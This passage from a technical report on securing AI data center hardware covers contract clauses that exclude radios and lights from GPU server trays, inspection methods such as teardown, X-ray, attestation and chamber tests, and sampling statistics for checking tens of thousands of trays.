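| Parts list | For each board, the supplier shall list every part by maker, part number and position, and mark the unpopulated ones. |
| Substitutions | The supplier shall give 90 days' written notice before changing any chip, module, connector or board version. |
| Subcontractors | The supplier shall include these terms in its contracts with every company that supplies a board, card, drive or power unit. |
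| Acceptance | If the buyer finds an excluded part in any unit, it may reject the whole delivery, and the supplier shall pay for its replacement. |

The radio clause covers receivers because a rule against transmitters alone would allow a GPS receiver, which time servers often use to keep accurate time. It also covers disabled parts because the wording "no Wi-Fi capability" might allow a chip whose Wi-Fi the factory has turned off in software. The clause on lights is narrower because removing the small diagnostic lights inside closed trays would mean altering many more boards for little benefit.

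The order also needs to name the exact product versions. A parts list that showed only "1 × computer module" would not have revealed the NanoKVM's microphone, so the buyer should ask for a parts list for every board, including boards that the supplier buys ready-made.

Factories routinely replace components that run short with approved equivalents, and for a resistor this makes no difference to security. Requiring notice of every such change would create too much paperwork for the buyer, so the wording above covers only chips, modules, connectors and board versions. A supplier may be unable to give ninety days' notice during a shortage, so the two sides can agree on alternatives in advance.

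Subcontractors are easy to miss. An AI company may have a contract with a server brand, which buys from an ODM, which buys a management card from a third company that uses a fourth company's module. Control SR-3(3) requires the terms in the main contract to appear in the subcontracts too, and Thiergart and colleagues extend the checks to "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". Few suppliers will show a customer all these contracts. A realistic minimum is a signed statement from the maker of each board with a processor, because those boards are the most likely to include a radio or audio option.

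The draft also asks developers to test for counterfeit parts, confirm where components come from and physically inspect them. Its rule on checks before acceptance, SR-5(2), covers a sample of accelerators, to confirm that features such as memory isolation work. A team already opening sample machines can also look for excluded parts. The contract should state how many machines the buyer may open and who pays for them, because a supplier may otherwise treat an opened tray as used.

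A special order also creates security risks. Anyone in the supply chain can tell from an unusual version number which boards are going to a high-security customer, which would help a state attacker who wants to tamper with hardware. Ordinary boards from general stock are harder to target. Special boards may also depend on one factory, while Thiergart and colleagues ask for several suppliers where feasible. Excluding radios has neither drawback when the standard product has no radios. A special version without indicator lights has both, and against a capable attacker they may outweigh the benefit.

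### What 20,000 altered trays might cost

Suppliers don't publish prices for altered boards, so every figure in the "Assumption" column below is assumed, including the price of a rack. The estimate also assumes that NVIDIA and the other makers would agree to build a version of the GB200 tray without externally visible lights. The first case is the fleet of 20,000 trays, or about 1,111 racks, and the second is a single Weight Enclave of 500 trays, or about 28 racks.

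| Item | Assumption | 20,000 trays | 500 trays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Five board or drive designs to alter, at $150,000 each | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Emissions and safety tests | One round for the whole rack, at $200,000 | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Extra spares | 2 percent of trays, at $15,000 for a set of altered boards and drives | $6 million | $0.15 million |
| Minimum order | 1,000 sets | None | $7.35 million |
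| Delay | Eight weeks, for racks that cost $3 million and last five years | $103 million | $2.6 million |
| Total | | $110 million | $11 million |

The engineering cost is small compared with the price of the fleet, about $3.3 billion on these assumptions. Without the delay, the alterations would add about $7 million, or $350 a tray. If engineering cost five times as much, the total would rise by only $3 million.

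The emissions tests may be a formality, since a board with fewer parts will rarely emit more radio noise. The Project Argus designers aimed for emissions 5 decibels below the legal limit for commercial equipment, but left formal approval to the maker of the complete server. The server maker therefore has to approve a change to one card, and may want to repeat the tests. Replacing a faceplate needs more care than removing a light, because the metal around the card's opening is part of the shielding.

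The delay accounts for most of the cost of the large order. The estimate spreads the price of the racks evenly over five years, so each week without them counts as a loss of about $12.8 million. An AI company racing its competitors would probably value the lost time more highly. The buyer can avoid most of this cost by asking for the change before the factory schedules production, or by accepting standard trays first and altered ones later.

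The small order is the more relevant case, because removing lights makes the most sense in a Weight Enclave. Engineering and testing cost the same for 500 trays as for 20,000, and the buyer also has to pay for 490 sets of boards it doesn't need. Excluding the delay, the alteration costs about $17,000 a tray, or about $2,200 if the factory waived its minimum order. The surplus boards would be useful as spares, but hardly any buyer needs one spare for every tray.

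Covering the lights costs far less. The 500 trays have 8,000 listed lights, and two technicians working together at ten seconds per light would need about 22 hours, or 44 paid hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, this costs $4,400. Covering the lights on the whole fleet's compute trays would cost less than $200,000. The savings would pay for many years of upkeep. For a machine already in production, a special version without lights is hard to justify on cost. It makes sense mainly as a request for the next generation, when engineers are designing new boards anyway and can leave the lights off without a second round of design and testing.

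## Checking the design and the first machines

A supplier may honestly but wrongly promise that its trays contain no radio, because it may never have checked what is inside the cards and modules it buys. The buyer therefore needs to examine at least one machine closely before accepting the rest. Software can do a small part of this work, but most of it takes a screwdriver, a camera, an X-ray machine and a shielded room. Even then, inspectors could miss a radio that stays silent inside an ordinary-looking chip.

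### Do undocumented radios turn up in practice?

Solar inverters, which convert power from panels or batteries into the alternating current used by the grid, are the most discussed case. In May 2025 Reuters reported, in a story republished by TechCentral, that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. The story relied on two unnamed people, one of whom said that experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Neither would name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found.

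The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the story as a smear. The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the finds. It said that manufacturers' disclosure of what their products can do was a significant challenge, and that an undisclosed function need not be malicious.

The department's laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters and found two that differed from their official documentation, as Nichola Groom of Reuters reported in February 2026. The department judged both differences unintentional and found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions. It sent the analysis to some energy companies but did not publish it. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), the department noted that "as built" documents often list only the communication features the manufacturer has activated.

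These results weaken the claim of sabotage but are not very reassuring for a buyer who relies on documents. Two in 30 is about 7 percent. With so few inverters, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 22 percent, even if the department had picked them at random. Server makers may keep better records than inverter makers, but the cause the department describes, a document that omits inactive features, could easily affect a server board too.

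The other official statements add less evidence than they seem to. In an August 2025 advisory, the US Federal Highway Administration warned of undocumented cellular radios in certain foreign-made inverters and battery management systems, which power road signs, traffic cameras and vehicle chargers. According to Reuters' *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), the agency told operators to list their inverters, scan them with spectrum analyzers (instruments that display radio signals by frequency) and disable or remove any undocumented radio. The Department of Transportation described the advisory as a summary of "public and unclassified reporting", so it may partly repeat the earlier news story.

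Green Power Denmark, a trade group, reported unexplained components in imported energy equipment in May 2025. In June it ruled out any link to the American inverter reports. Almost six months after the first Reuters story, a critic quoted by pv magazine pointed out that nobody had published a documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit device.

In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-made inverters to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The passages it quotes from the underlying decision concern the inverters' ordinary remote connections, not hidden radios. In August the government narrowed the listing to inverters that meet a technical definition of "utility-interactive", according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Data centers' backup power systems also contain inverters and batteries, many of which probably fall outside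 that definition. Operators should inspect them for radios whether or not they are on the list.

### Trackers in AI servers

Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (August 2025) reports that American authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they suspect are bound for China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro.

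The trackers are usually in the packaging, but in one 2024 case two people said a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and some inside the servers. A third person had seen pictures of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone, from Dell and Super Micro machines.

No company or agency confirmed this. Dell said it was "not aware" of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and Super Micro said it doesn't disclose its security practices. The FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and NVIDIA declined to comment. A US court filing against two people accused of smuggling chips offers some support. It quotes a message telling one of them to look carefully for a tracker on a set of servers, which shows that smugglers expected trackers but not that they found any. The practice is decades old. According to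 a court decision cited by Reuters, customs officers intercepted a crate from a 1985 Hughes Aircraft shipment at a Houston airport and installed a tracking device.

A lawful buyer is unlikely to receive one of these radios, since the sources said that the authorities target only shipments under investigation. But somebody was reportedly able to put a radio inside a finished server between the factory and the customer, and a foreign intelligence service with access to the same warehouse could do it too. Such a device can run on its own battery without being connected to the server, and it would not be on any parts list.

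A buyer who finds a tracker should keep the machine out of the secure area, photograph the device and call a lawyer before removing it, because the tracker may be part of a lawful investigation.

### The paper check

The inspectors start with documents, because these are quick to read and help them know what to look for. For each board, the buyer needs the parts list, the wiring diagram, and the file the factory's machine uses to place each part. The inspectors look up every chip and module by its exact part number and compare it with the exclusion list in the contract.

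In some chip families, the part numbers of the versions with and without Wi-Fi differ by only one letter. Ready-made modules need the same check, as the NanoKVM's microphone showed. The board drawings can also reveal a radio. A printed antenna looks like a short zigzag or folded strip at the edge of a board, with no copper in the area around it. If the drawings show an antenna but the parts list shows no radio, the factory has probably left the radio off this version. The inspectors should then check that the radio's solder pads are empty.

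The paper check finds parts the manufacturer has listed, including those it has switched off or left off the board. It can't find a part added in transit, a substitution the factory didn't record, or a function the chip's maker doesn't advertise.

### Taking the reference unit apart

The reference unit is the machine that the buyer takes apart and documents so that staff can compare others with it. The buyer should choose it from delivered stock without telling the supplier in advance which one, because a sample picked by the supplier shows only what the supplier can build when it knows the machine will be inspected.

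Inspectors should begin with the packaging, where people reportedly found most of the trackers, and then weigh the machine. Next they open the lid and remove one item at a time: the BMC card if there is one, the network cards, drives, fans and cables, and finally the cold plates over the GPUs. They photograph each item and match it to an entry in the documents. If an item has no entry, they label it and ask the supplier to explain it. They should also check thick cable ends and plastic covers, since an added device doesn't have to be on a circuit board.

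Security teams that sweep offices for bugs often use a non-linear junction detector, which can detect electronics even when they are switched off. It is useless on a server, which is full of electronics, but it works on empty packaging, plastic panels and bare metal rails.

The teardown is the best way to catch an added device or an extra module, but the supplier may refuse to take the machine back afterward. The later steps need a working machine, so a buyer with only one should run them before removing the cold plates. A buyer with two from the same delivery can dismantle one and run the other. The two machines may contain different parts, so inspectors should at least open the lid of the running one and compare it with the photographs.

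### Photographs and X-rays

Next, the inspectors photograph both sides of every board, using the same camera position and lighting each time so that software can compare the pictures later. They check the markings on each chip against the parts list. Many small components have no markings, and metal shields or heat spreaders cover some of the larger ones.

X-rays can reveal a chip inside a shield, a component between two boards, something extra in a connector's housing, or the solder joints below a large processor. Thiergart and colleagues call for "radiographic examination, material analysis, and electrical testing" of critical components before first use and at intervals afterward. NIST's discussion of the same control, SR-10, gives reasons to inspect again, including changes in the packaging, the specifications or the factory's location.

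A flat X-ray image puts both sides of the board on top of each other, and the thick copper in a GPU board hides much of the detail. Three-dimensional scanning separates the layers but works best on small boards, because the object has to rotate close to the source. X-ray inspection also can't distinguish a plain controller from one with a radio inside if the two look alike. Material analysis can show that the solder or plastic differs from that of a genuine part, but it won't detect an unwanted function in a genuine part.

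A full set of scans for every board in a GPU tray may be impractical. The BMC board is the best candidate for the closest examination because it is smaller and simpler than the GPU board, and a radio there would be the most useful to an attacker.

### Comparing boards by image and by electrical measurement

Human inspectors are bad at spotting one extra component among thousands, so it makes sense to compare boards automatically with a known good one. Software can line up a photograph or X-ray of a board with a reference image and mark the differences. An instrument can also measure how boards respond to small test signals, usually on their power lines, and flag any that respond differently from known good ones. A chip connected to the power supply slightly changes this response even when the chip is idle.

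Image comparison produces many false alarms because good boards differ. Factories use capacitors from several makers, labels shift and solder sets differently each time. If a board has 5,000 components and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, an inspector has five false alarms to check on every board. That is easy for one board, but a team that checks hundreds will be tempted to loosen the threshold until the software also misses a real addition.

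Small additions to large boards are hard to detect by electrical measurement. Capacitors commonly vary by 10 or 20 percent from their stated values, and a whole batch may be off in the same direction, so normal variation between GPU boards could hide the effect of a small radio chip. Temperature also affects the readings.

Measuring the power consumption of the whole tray won't reveal a radio. A GB200 tray's share of the rack's power is at most 6.7 kilowatts, and a radio that draws a third of a watt would add 0.005 percent to that. The difference is easier to measure on a BMC card by itself. No electrical test will find a battery-powered tracker that isn't connected to the board.

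Laboratory detection rates are a poor guide to detection on a GPU tray, because a test on small, flat, uncovered boards from one production run avoids most of these problems. Thiergart and colleagues name the inspection techniques but don't set a minimum detection rate.

A buyer can measure its own inspectors' detection rate. A technician solders harmless extra components onto some spare boards and mixes them with untouched ones, and the inspectors examine them all without knowing which is which. If they find all of 20 planted parts, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that they would find at least 86 percent of similar ones. To show 95 percent detection at the same confidence, they would have to find 59 out of 59. The test doesn't measure detection of kinds of part that nobody planted, so the set should include a component under a shield and one that replaces an existing chip. The untouched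 boards are needed because an inspector who flagged everything would also score 100 percent.

### Querying the machine

An administrator needs only a few minutes to list the devices that a server reports. The operating system lists those on USB and on PCI, the main internal connection for network cards and GPUs. The BMC has its own inventory. On a GB200 tray, the inspectors should query all four management processors as well as the main computer, and start the machine from their own copy of the operating system instead of the one installed at the factory.

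A software inventory of the hardware easily finds a Wi-Fi card in a standard slot or a USB adapter left in by mistake, but finding nothing doesn't prove that these parts are absent. A chip on a simple serial connection may never identify itself, so software finds it only if a programmer already knows it is there. Firmware can switch off a PCI device before the operating system starts, which removes it from the list but not from the board. A radio wired only to the BMC may not appear in the main computer's inventory at all. Indicator lights and buzzers are often connected to plain control pins, which look the same to software whether or not anything is attached.

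The query also relies on the firmware that the inspectors are worried about. An attacker who controls the BMC can remove an entry from its inventory. Even if the firmware hasn't been tampered with, an empty result means only that no device responded in a way the software recognizes, so it can't prove that a part is absent.

Commercial tools have the same limit. Eclypsium's *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a sales document aimed at the US military, promises "complete component-level visibility" and an automatic parts list covering GPUs and network equipment. The product also compares firmware with a database of more than 15 million known good versions. This could help find altered firmware, but the document has no test results and doesn't explain how software would detect a component that never responds to it.

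### What certificates and attestation can vouch for

Attestation lets a machine prove something about itself with a cryptographic signature. A protected chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), holds a secret key and signs a record of the firmware and software that the machine has started. The buyer compares this record with approved values. The internet standards body IETF (2024) describes such a workflow for network devices. It checks the integrity of the installed firmware and software, so it would not reveal a microphone or an idle radio, which changes neither.

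A platform certificate covers hardware. Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022) built and tested a system around this idea with several manufacturers. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (NIST Special Publication 1800-34) describes the process. The manufacturer first records a machine's attributes, such as its components, and ties the signed record to the machine's identity. When the machine arrives, the customer checks the signature, reads the actual attributes with software and compares them with the record. Staff can repeat the comparison while the machine is in use.

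Checking a server against its signed certificate is a good defense against swapped parts. If someone in a warehouse replaces a drive, the new drive's identity won't match the certificate. The check may also reveal an added card if the card responds on PCI or USB, because the software will find a device that the certificate doesn't list.

The certificate check will pass if a radio doesn't respond, because there is nothing to compare. It will also pass if the radio is part of the board's design, because a certificate normally identifies the board by maker, model and serial number and doesn't list the hundreds or thousands of parts soldered to it. The signature then correctly shows that the board is genuine, even though it includes a radio. A compromised manufacturer could also sign a false certificate.

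Boyens and colleagues exclude any protection that the customer can't verify electronically, which rules out checks that require opening the case. They describe some of the tools as proofs of concept and tell adopters to expect gaps. Their equipment list includes ordinary Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers, several laptops and Seagate hard drives, but no GPU server.

The tests that buyers run on sample accelerators under the SL5 draft include checking that attestation produces valid signatures and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. These two tests check protections for the models inside the accelerator, but a tray could pass both and still have a Bluetooth chip on its management card.

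### Measuring radio emissions

Radio measurements need a shielded chamber, because outside signals such as the building's Wi-Fi would otherwise hide a weak transmitter. An antenna in the chamber feeds a spectrum analyzer, and the engineers record signals from the machine when it is plugged in but switched off, when it is idle, and when it is working hard. When the machine is switched off, the BMC is still running but the rest of the machine is quiet. A busy machine gives off much more electrical noise, which can hide a weak signal, but the engineers still test it because a radio might transmit only when the machine has work to do.

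An active Wi-Fi radio is easy to detect. The US limit for unintended emissions from Class A equipment at Wi-Fi frequencies is 300 microvolts per meter, measured 10 meters away. A Wi-Fi radio transmitting at a typical 100 milliwatts produces roughly 170,000 microvolts per meter at that distance. Even though Wi-Fi spreads its energy over a wide channel, the signal is far above anything a compliant server should emit. A low-power Bluetooth chip has a weaker signal but would still be easy to detect.

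The chamber test does not detect a radio that is silent during the test, whether it is a receiver or a transmitter that happens to be off. A one-hour test has about a 4 percent chance of catching a device that transmits briefly once a day, so the machine should stay in the chamber for several days if the schedule allows.

Shielding can also keep a cellular radio quiet, because phones and cellular modules normally listen for a network before they transmit, and there is none inside the chamber. The engineers therefore need to supply one with a base station simulator, which is standard equipment in phone-testing laboratories. They should also provide a Wi-Fi access point and a Bluetooth device for part of the test and watch for any reply. This would improve on a plain spectrum scan like the one the highway advisory recommends.

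A GB200 tray is hard to test because it needs liquid cooling and direct current from the rack's power shelves, and few buyers have a test chamber that can supply both. The manufacturer must have tested the equipment somewhere to declare that it complies with the radio rules, so the easiest option may be to rent time in that laboratory and have the buyer's engineer test the buyer's own machine there. The manufacturer's old compliance report isn't a substitute, because the manufacturer chose the machine that was tested and the report may not cover the buyer's board version.

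### Photographing the machine in the dark

The last step costs little. The inspectors put the closed machine in a dark room and photograph every side in long exposures, using a camera on a tripod. They repeat this with the machine plugged in but switched off, starting up, idle and busy. They also switch on the identity light and cause a few harmless faults, such as unplugging a network cable, because some lights come on only when something fails.

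If the photographs show more lights than the manuals list, the supplier has to account for each extra one. The manuals list 16 for a GB200 tray with four cache drives. If the buyer ordered a tray without visible lights, any bright spot is a defect, including light from inside that escapes through the ventilation holes. A camera without an infrared filter will also pick up infrared lights, which people can't see.

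The photographs don't show lights that stayed off during the test, so the wiring diagram is the only practical way to find a light that comes on during a rare fault.

### Which step finds which part

The steps make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The table lists them against examples of parts that a buyer might worry about. Its entries are judgments based on how each step works, not measured results.

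| Hidden part | Best chance of finding it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi chip that the maker lists but has switched off | Paper check | Software query, radio test |
| Wi-Fi card that somebody added in a standard slot | Software query, teardown | Paper check |
| Battery-powered tracker inside the case | Teardown | Paper check, software query, certificate |
| Microphone on a ready-made board inside another product | That board's own parts list, photographs | Software query on the server, radio test |
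| Radio chip under a metal shield | X-ray | Photographs, certificate |
| Radio function inside a chip sold as something else | Radio test, if the chip transmits | Every other step |
| Light that comes on only after a rare fault | Wiring diagram | Dark photographs |

A radio hidden inside an ordinary-looking chip is the hardest to check for. An attacker would have to corrupt the chip's design or manufacture, and the chip would still need an antenna, although ordinary wiring can serve as a poor one. The attackers in the SL5 draft could do this, but it is much harder than hiding a tracker in a box. A buyer who is concerned about this has to rely on the shielded rack and radio monitoring, because inspecting one machine can't rule it out.

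The files from the reference unit are the standard for every later check, so the buyer should keep them where the supplier and ordinary data center staff can't change them. The files should include the photographs, X-rays, device lists, radio measurements, the version number of every board and the firmware version. When the supplier changes a board version, the old reference no longer applies to that board and the team has to open a new machine, though it can often limit the closest inspection to the board that changed.

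## Checking tens of thousands of machines

A buyer of 20,000 trays can't take them all apart to look for parts the contract excludes. It can open a random sample, run quicker checks on every tray, or do both. The size of the sample depends on how many trays with excluded parts the buyer is prepared to miss.

### How many trays to open

Statisticians call this method acceptance sampling, and tables for it date from the 1930s. Suppose 1 percent of the trays are faulty. A tray picked at random has a 99 percent chance of being good. The chance that two picks are both good is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, and the chance that 299 are all good is just under 5 percent. So 299 picks have at least a 95 percent chance of including a faulty tray. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a table from the US food safety inspectorate, uses the same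 calculation.

This sum allows the inspector to pick the same tray twice, which nobody would do in practice. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, derived a better formula for election officials who recount a sample of precincts by hand. For a fleet of N trays with D faulty, and a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, it is:

sample = (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

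If inspectors open a tenth of the fleet, each faulty tray has a 90 percent chance of staying closed, and the chance that all D of them stay closed is roughly 0.9 to the power D. The first bracket is the share of the fleet that inspectors must open to bring this chance down to 5 percent. The second is a small correction, because if one faulty tray stays closed, the next is slightly more likely to be opened. Aslam and colleagues prove that the formula never gives too small a sample, and that at this confidence level the sample is at most two trays larger than necessary.

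For 20,000 trays, the formula gives a sample of 296 if 1 percent are faulty and about 2,780 if 0.1 percent are. If only one tray is faulty, the sample is 19,000, because inspectors must open 95 percent of the trays to have a 95 percent chance of opening the faulty one.

The sample needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet when the share of faulty trays stays the same. If 1 percent of trays are faulty, a fleet of 2,000 needs a sample of 277 and a fleet of 100,000 needs 298. Opening a fixed 1 percent is therefore a poor rule, as Aslam and colleagues point out about the fixed rates some US states set for election audits. At the same fault rate, opening 1 percent of 20,000 trays gives an 87 percent chance of finding a faulty one, but opening 1 percent of a 500-tray order gives a 5 percent chance.

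A clean sample of 296 is good evidence that fewer than 200 trays are faulty, but weak evidence that none are. If 50 were faulty, the sample would still be clean almost half the time. PNNL's *Design Acceptance Sampling*, a help page from a US national laboratory, describes a version of the method that allows some failures in the sample, which is reasonable for defects like scratched paint. For radios the buyer should allow none, so finding one should halt acceptance and start a wider search.

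The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize a faulty tray when they open one. A team that finds all 20 planted parts in the blind test described earlier can claim a detection rate of at least 86 percent. Dividing the sample of 296 by that rate raises it to about 344. If only one tray is faulty, no sample is big enough, because at that rate inspectors would have only an 86 percent chance of finding it even if they opened all 20,000.

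### Staff hours

The times below are assumptions. A lid-off check takes two people 45 minutes to slide out a tray, open it, photograph the inside, compare it with the reference unit and close it again. A full teardown, with photographs of both sides of every board, takes two people a working day.

| Faulty trays in 20,000 | Trays to open | Hours for lid-off checks | Hours for full teardowns |
|---|---|---|---|
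| 200 (1 percent) | 296 | 444 | 4,700 |
| 20 (0.1 percent) | 2,780 | 4,200 | 44,500 |
| 1 | 19,000 | 28,500 | 304,000 |

The last figure equals about 170 people working for a year. Any company that can buy the fleet can afford the work in the first row, and the work in the second if inspectors only lift the lid.

Calendar time limits radio testing before staffing does. If each tray spends three days in the shielded chamber, testing 296 trays in one chamber would take almost two and a half years.

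### Mistakes and chosen machines

Sampling works well against factory mistakes because they tend to repeat. A factory that runs short of one module and fits a version with Wi-Fi instead will probably do so on hundreds of boards, and nobody is trying to keep those boards away from the inspectors.

An attacker may need to alter only a few trays. If three of the 20,000 contain an added radio, a sample of 296 has about a 4 percent chance of including at least one.

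Aslam and colleagues designed their formula for an adversary who corrupts as few precincts as possible. In an election, the auditor can work out that minimum, D, from the winning margin. In their example, the winner leads by 1 percent in a county with 400 precincts, and a cheat who changes at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct must corrupt at least ten precincts to change the outcome. A data center has no equivalent of that margin, and one altered tray in the right room may be enough to leak a key.

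The calculation also fails if the attacker knows which trays the inspectors will open. A malicious supplier that has always seen customers inspect the first pallet will put every altered tray on a later one.

### Choosing the sample

The buyer should draw the sample itself, after delivery, from a list of every serial number that arrived. It can use a random number generator or dice, with two people present so that one bribed employee can't steer the choice. The selection should stay secret until inspectors collect the trays. Inspectors have to open every selected tray, even when it is inconvenient, because otherwise an insider could keep a tampered rack from being checked by saying it is busy.

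Random choice can also make the attacker's job harder. Suppose the buyer orders all 20,000 trays as ordinary stock and only afterward picks 500 at random to go into Weight Enclaves. Each altered tray then has a 2.5 percent chance of ending up in an enclave, so the attacker must alter about 28 to have an even chance of getting one in. A random sample of 2,780 trays would include at least one of those 28 about 98 percent of the time, while a sample of 296 would do so only about a third of the time.

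This works only if the enclave trays are the same as the others, which is another reason not to order a special version without lights. However, NIST's discussion of control SR-9(1), which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, supports customization because it can make substitutions easier to detect. A buyer can get both benefits by ordering standard trays and adding its own seals or markings once they arrive.

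Factory mistakes cluster in production lots, meaning boards of one version from one factory run. Suppose the fleet came in 20 lots of 1,000 trays. A random sample of 300 would average 15 trays per lot, but some lots might have only a handful. Sampling 15 from each lot takes no more inspections and gives a 95 percent chance of catching any lot in which about 18 percent or more of the trays are faulty. This helps most with small lots. If 100 trays came from a substitute factory and all had the wrong module, a random sample of 296 from the whole fleet would miss them more than a fifth of the time, while checking one tray from each lot would always catch them.

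Applying the full 1 percent standard to every lot separately requires far more inspection. Each lot of 1,000 would need a sample of 258, or 5,160 trays in all. That is probably too many for the ordinary fleet, but a buyer can apply the standard to the first lot after a board version changes.

Sampling works poorly for small groups of important machines. Aslam and colleagues calculate that in a group of 500, finding at least one bad item takes a sample of 225 if five are bad and 475 if only one is. A buyer who needs to find a single bad tray among 500 enclave trays may as well open all of them.

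### Checks for every tray

Nuclear inspectors have long divided their checks by cost. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the first level detects missing items. The next uses weighing and radiation measurements, which are accurate to between 1 and 10 percent. Inspectors send only some items for laboratory analysis, which is about ten times more precise but uses up some of the material. A server buyer can similarly run the cheap checks on every machine and the destructive ones on only a few.

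Factory photographs are probably the best cheap check. The factory takes them anyway, so a buyer can ask for the images, filed by board serial number. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) describes software that learns the normal variation from 20 to 100 reference boards, then flags missing, added or swapped parts. Weiss claims more than 99 percent accuracy and less than a second of analysis per board.

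Weiss works for Cybord, a company in this business, and nobody has peer-reviewed the paper. In his own results, the first stage of the software, which locates the components, missed 4 percent of them on clean boards. That would be 200 on a board with 5,000 components, although a later stage compares the layout with the reference boards and may catch some of those.

A compromised factory could supply pictures of good boards. Inspectors can guard against this by comparing the factory's images with their own photographs of the sampled trays, including small details such as the position of a label or a blob of solder. The images also can't show anything added to a board later.

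The query at first boot takes little effort, because a script can run it on thousands of trays at once. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) says an organization would ideally test every device on delivery, and recommends an automated check of the platform certificate. It also suggests a contract clause under which any server that fails counts as defective and is returned. The query can catch a forgotten Wi-Fi card on a single tray, but it can't find a part that never responds.

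For the last check, two people turn off the hall lights and photograph the front and back of each rack. At two minutes a side, 1,111 racks take 74 hours, or 148 staff hours. The two people can carry a radio scanner on the same walk. This check also covers the switches and power shelves.

Teardowns, X-rays and chamber tests are practical only for a sample of the machines. Weiss says X-ray imaging and electrical testing are expensive and impractical for real-time inspection of large volumes, though he has an interest in saying so. The lid-off check is cheap enough to use on hundreds of trays, or even a few thousand.

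### What the SL5 draft requires

SR-5(2), one of two controls in the SL5 draft that cover this work, requires an assessment before acceptance. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to "a sample of AI accelerators" to confirm that their security features work. They don't say how large the sample should be or who should choose it.

A small sample may be enough for that purpose. If the firmware check on a chip has a design flaw, every chip of that version has it, so testing five will reveal as much as testing 500. An added radio, however, could be in one tray and not the next. NIST's own discussion of SR-5(2) is broader than the draft's guidance and includes visual or X-ray inspection for tampering and backdoors. A buyer can therefore cite the control as a basis for looking for excluded parts, but needs a much larger sample.

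NIST's SR-10 covers physical inspection and lets each organization choose which components to inspect, and whether to do so at random, at set intervals or when something looks wrong. Thiergart and colleagues leave those choices open but ask for inspections of "critical hardware components" before first use and periodically afterward.

The staff time required depends almost entirely on which trays count as "critical". If X-raying the small boards in a tray takes two staff hours, a company that considers every tray critical needs 40,000 hours before it can switch on the fleet, while one that counts only its 500 enclave trays needs 1,000. A later version of the draft would be easier to audit if it stated a fault rate and a confidence level, from which anyone could calculate the sample size.

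### Has anyone done this?

A search found no published account of anyone physically inspecting tens of thousands of servers for unwanted parts, though cloud companies may well do this without publishing it. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a January 2026 NIST event where speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone. The summary includes no inspection figures.

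The closest case is Supermicro's. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government spies had tampered with the company's equipment, which Supermicro denied. That December, Supermicro (2018) told customers that an outside firm had tested "a representative sample" of its motherboards. The sample included the type shown in Bloomberg's article, boards bought by companies named in it, and newer boards. The firm found no evidence of malicious hardware, according to *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018).

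It made sense to include boards bought by the supposed victims, because a targeted attack would be concentrated there. But the strength of a clean result depends on the number of boards tested. If thirty boards chosen at random were all clean, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that the tampering rate was below about 10 percent, and the alleged operation could easily have affected a smaller share than that.

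### A plan for 20,000 trays

This plan assumes 500 enclave trays, chosen at random after delivery, and 19,500 others from 20 production lots. The staff times are again assumptions. For the first two checks, software flags one tray in 50 for a person to look at.

| Check | Trays | Time assumed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory photographs | All | 15 minutes per flagged tray | 100 |
| Device query at first boot | All | 30 minutes per flagged tray | 200 |
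| Dark-hall photographs and radio scan | All, in 1,111 racks | 8 staff minutes per rack | 148 |
| Lid-off check, ordinary fleet | 300, or 15 per lot | 1.5 hours | 450 |
| Lid-off check, enclaves | All 500 | 1.5 hours | 750 |
| X-ray of small boards, enclaves | All 500 | 2 hours | 1,000 |
| Full teardown | 20, or one per lot | 16 hours | 320 |
| Chamber test | 5 | 24 hours | 120 |
| Total | | | About 3,100 |

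At $100 an hour, the labor costs about $310,000, or roughly a hundredth of 1 percent of the price of the fleet. The hardware lost to teardowns may cost more. A tray is worth up to $167,000 if a rack costs $3 million, so the buyer could lose up to $3.3 million if the manufacturer refuses to honor the warranty on all 20 dismantled trays. Using trays that arrived broken would save most of that, but they wouldn't be a random sample.

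The buyer could meet SR-10's requirement for periodic inspection by repeating the 300 lid-off checks each year on a new random sample. The device query can run again at every restart.

The plan is weakest at detecting a handful of altered trays in the ordinary fleet. If ten of the 19,500 trays contain a radio that doesn't respond to a query, the lid-off sample has about a 14 percent chance of including at least one of them. The factory photographs might show the others, but only if the radio was there when the factory took the picture. Raising the sample to 2,780 would increase that chance to about 79 percent and take roughly 3,700 more staff hours, which is worth considering if valuable research runs on that part of the network.

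A larger sample won't help inspectors find a radio inside an ordinary-looking chip, because they will see nothing wrong even when they open the tray that contains it. It also won't help them find a part that the first inspection missed if that part is in every tray, including the reference unit.

The plan also calls for opening only compute trays. The required sample size barely depends on fleet size, so each other type of equipment needs its own sample, nearly as large. Sampling the GPU-link switch trays, management switches and power shelves would add about 870 units, or 1,300 hours at the lid-off rate. Each of these checks is valid only until someone next opens the machine.

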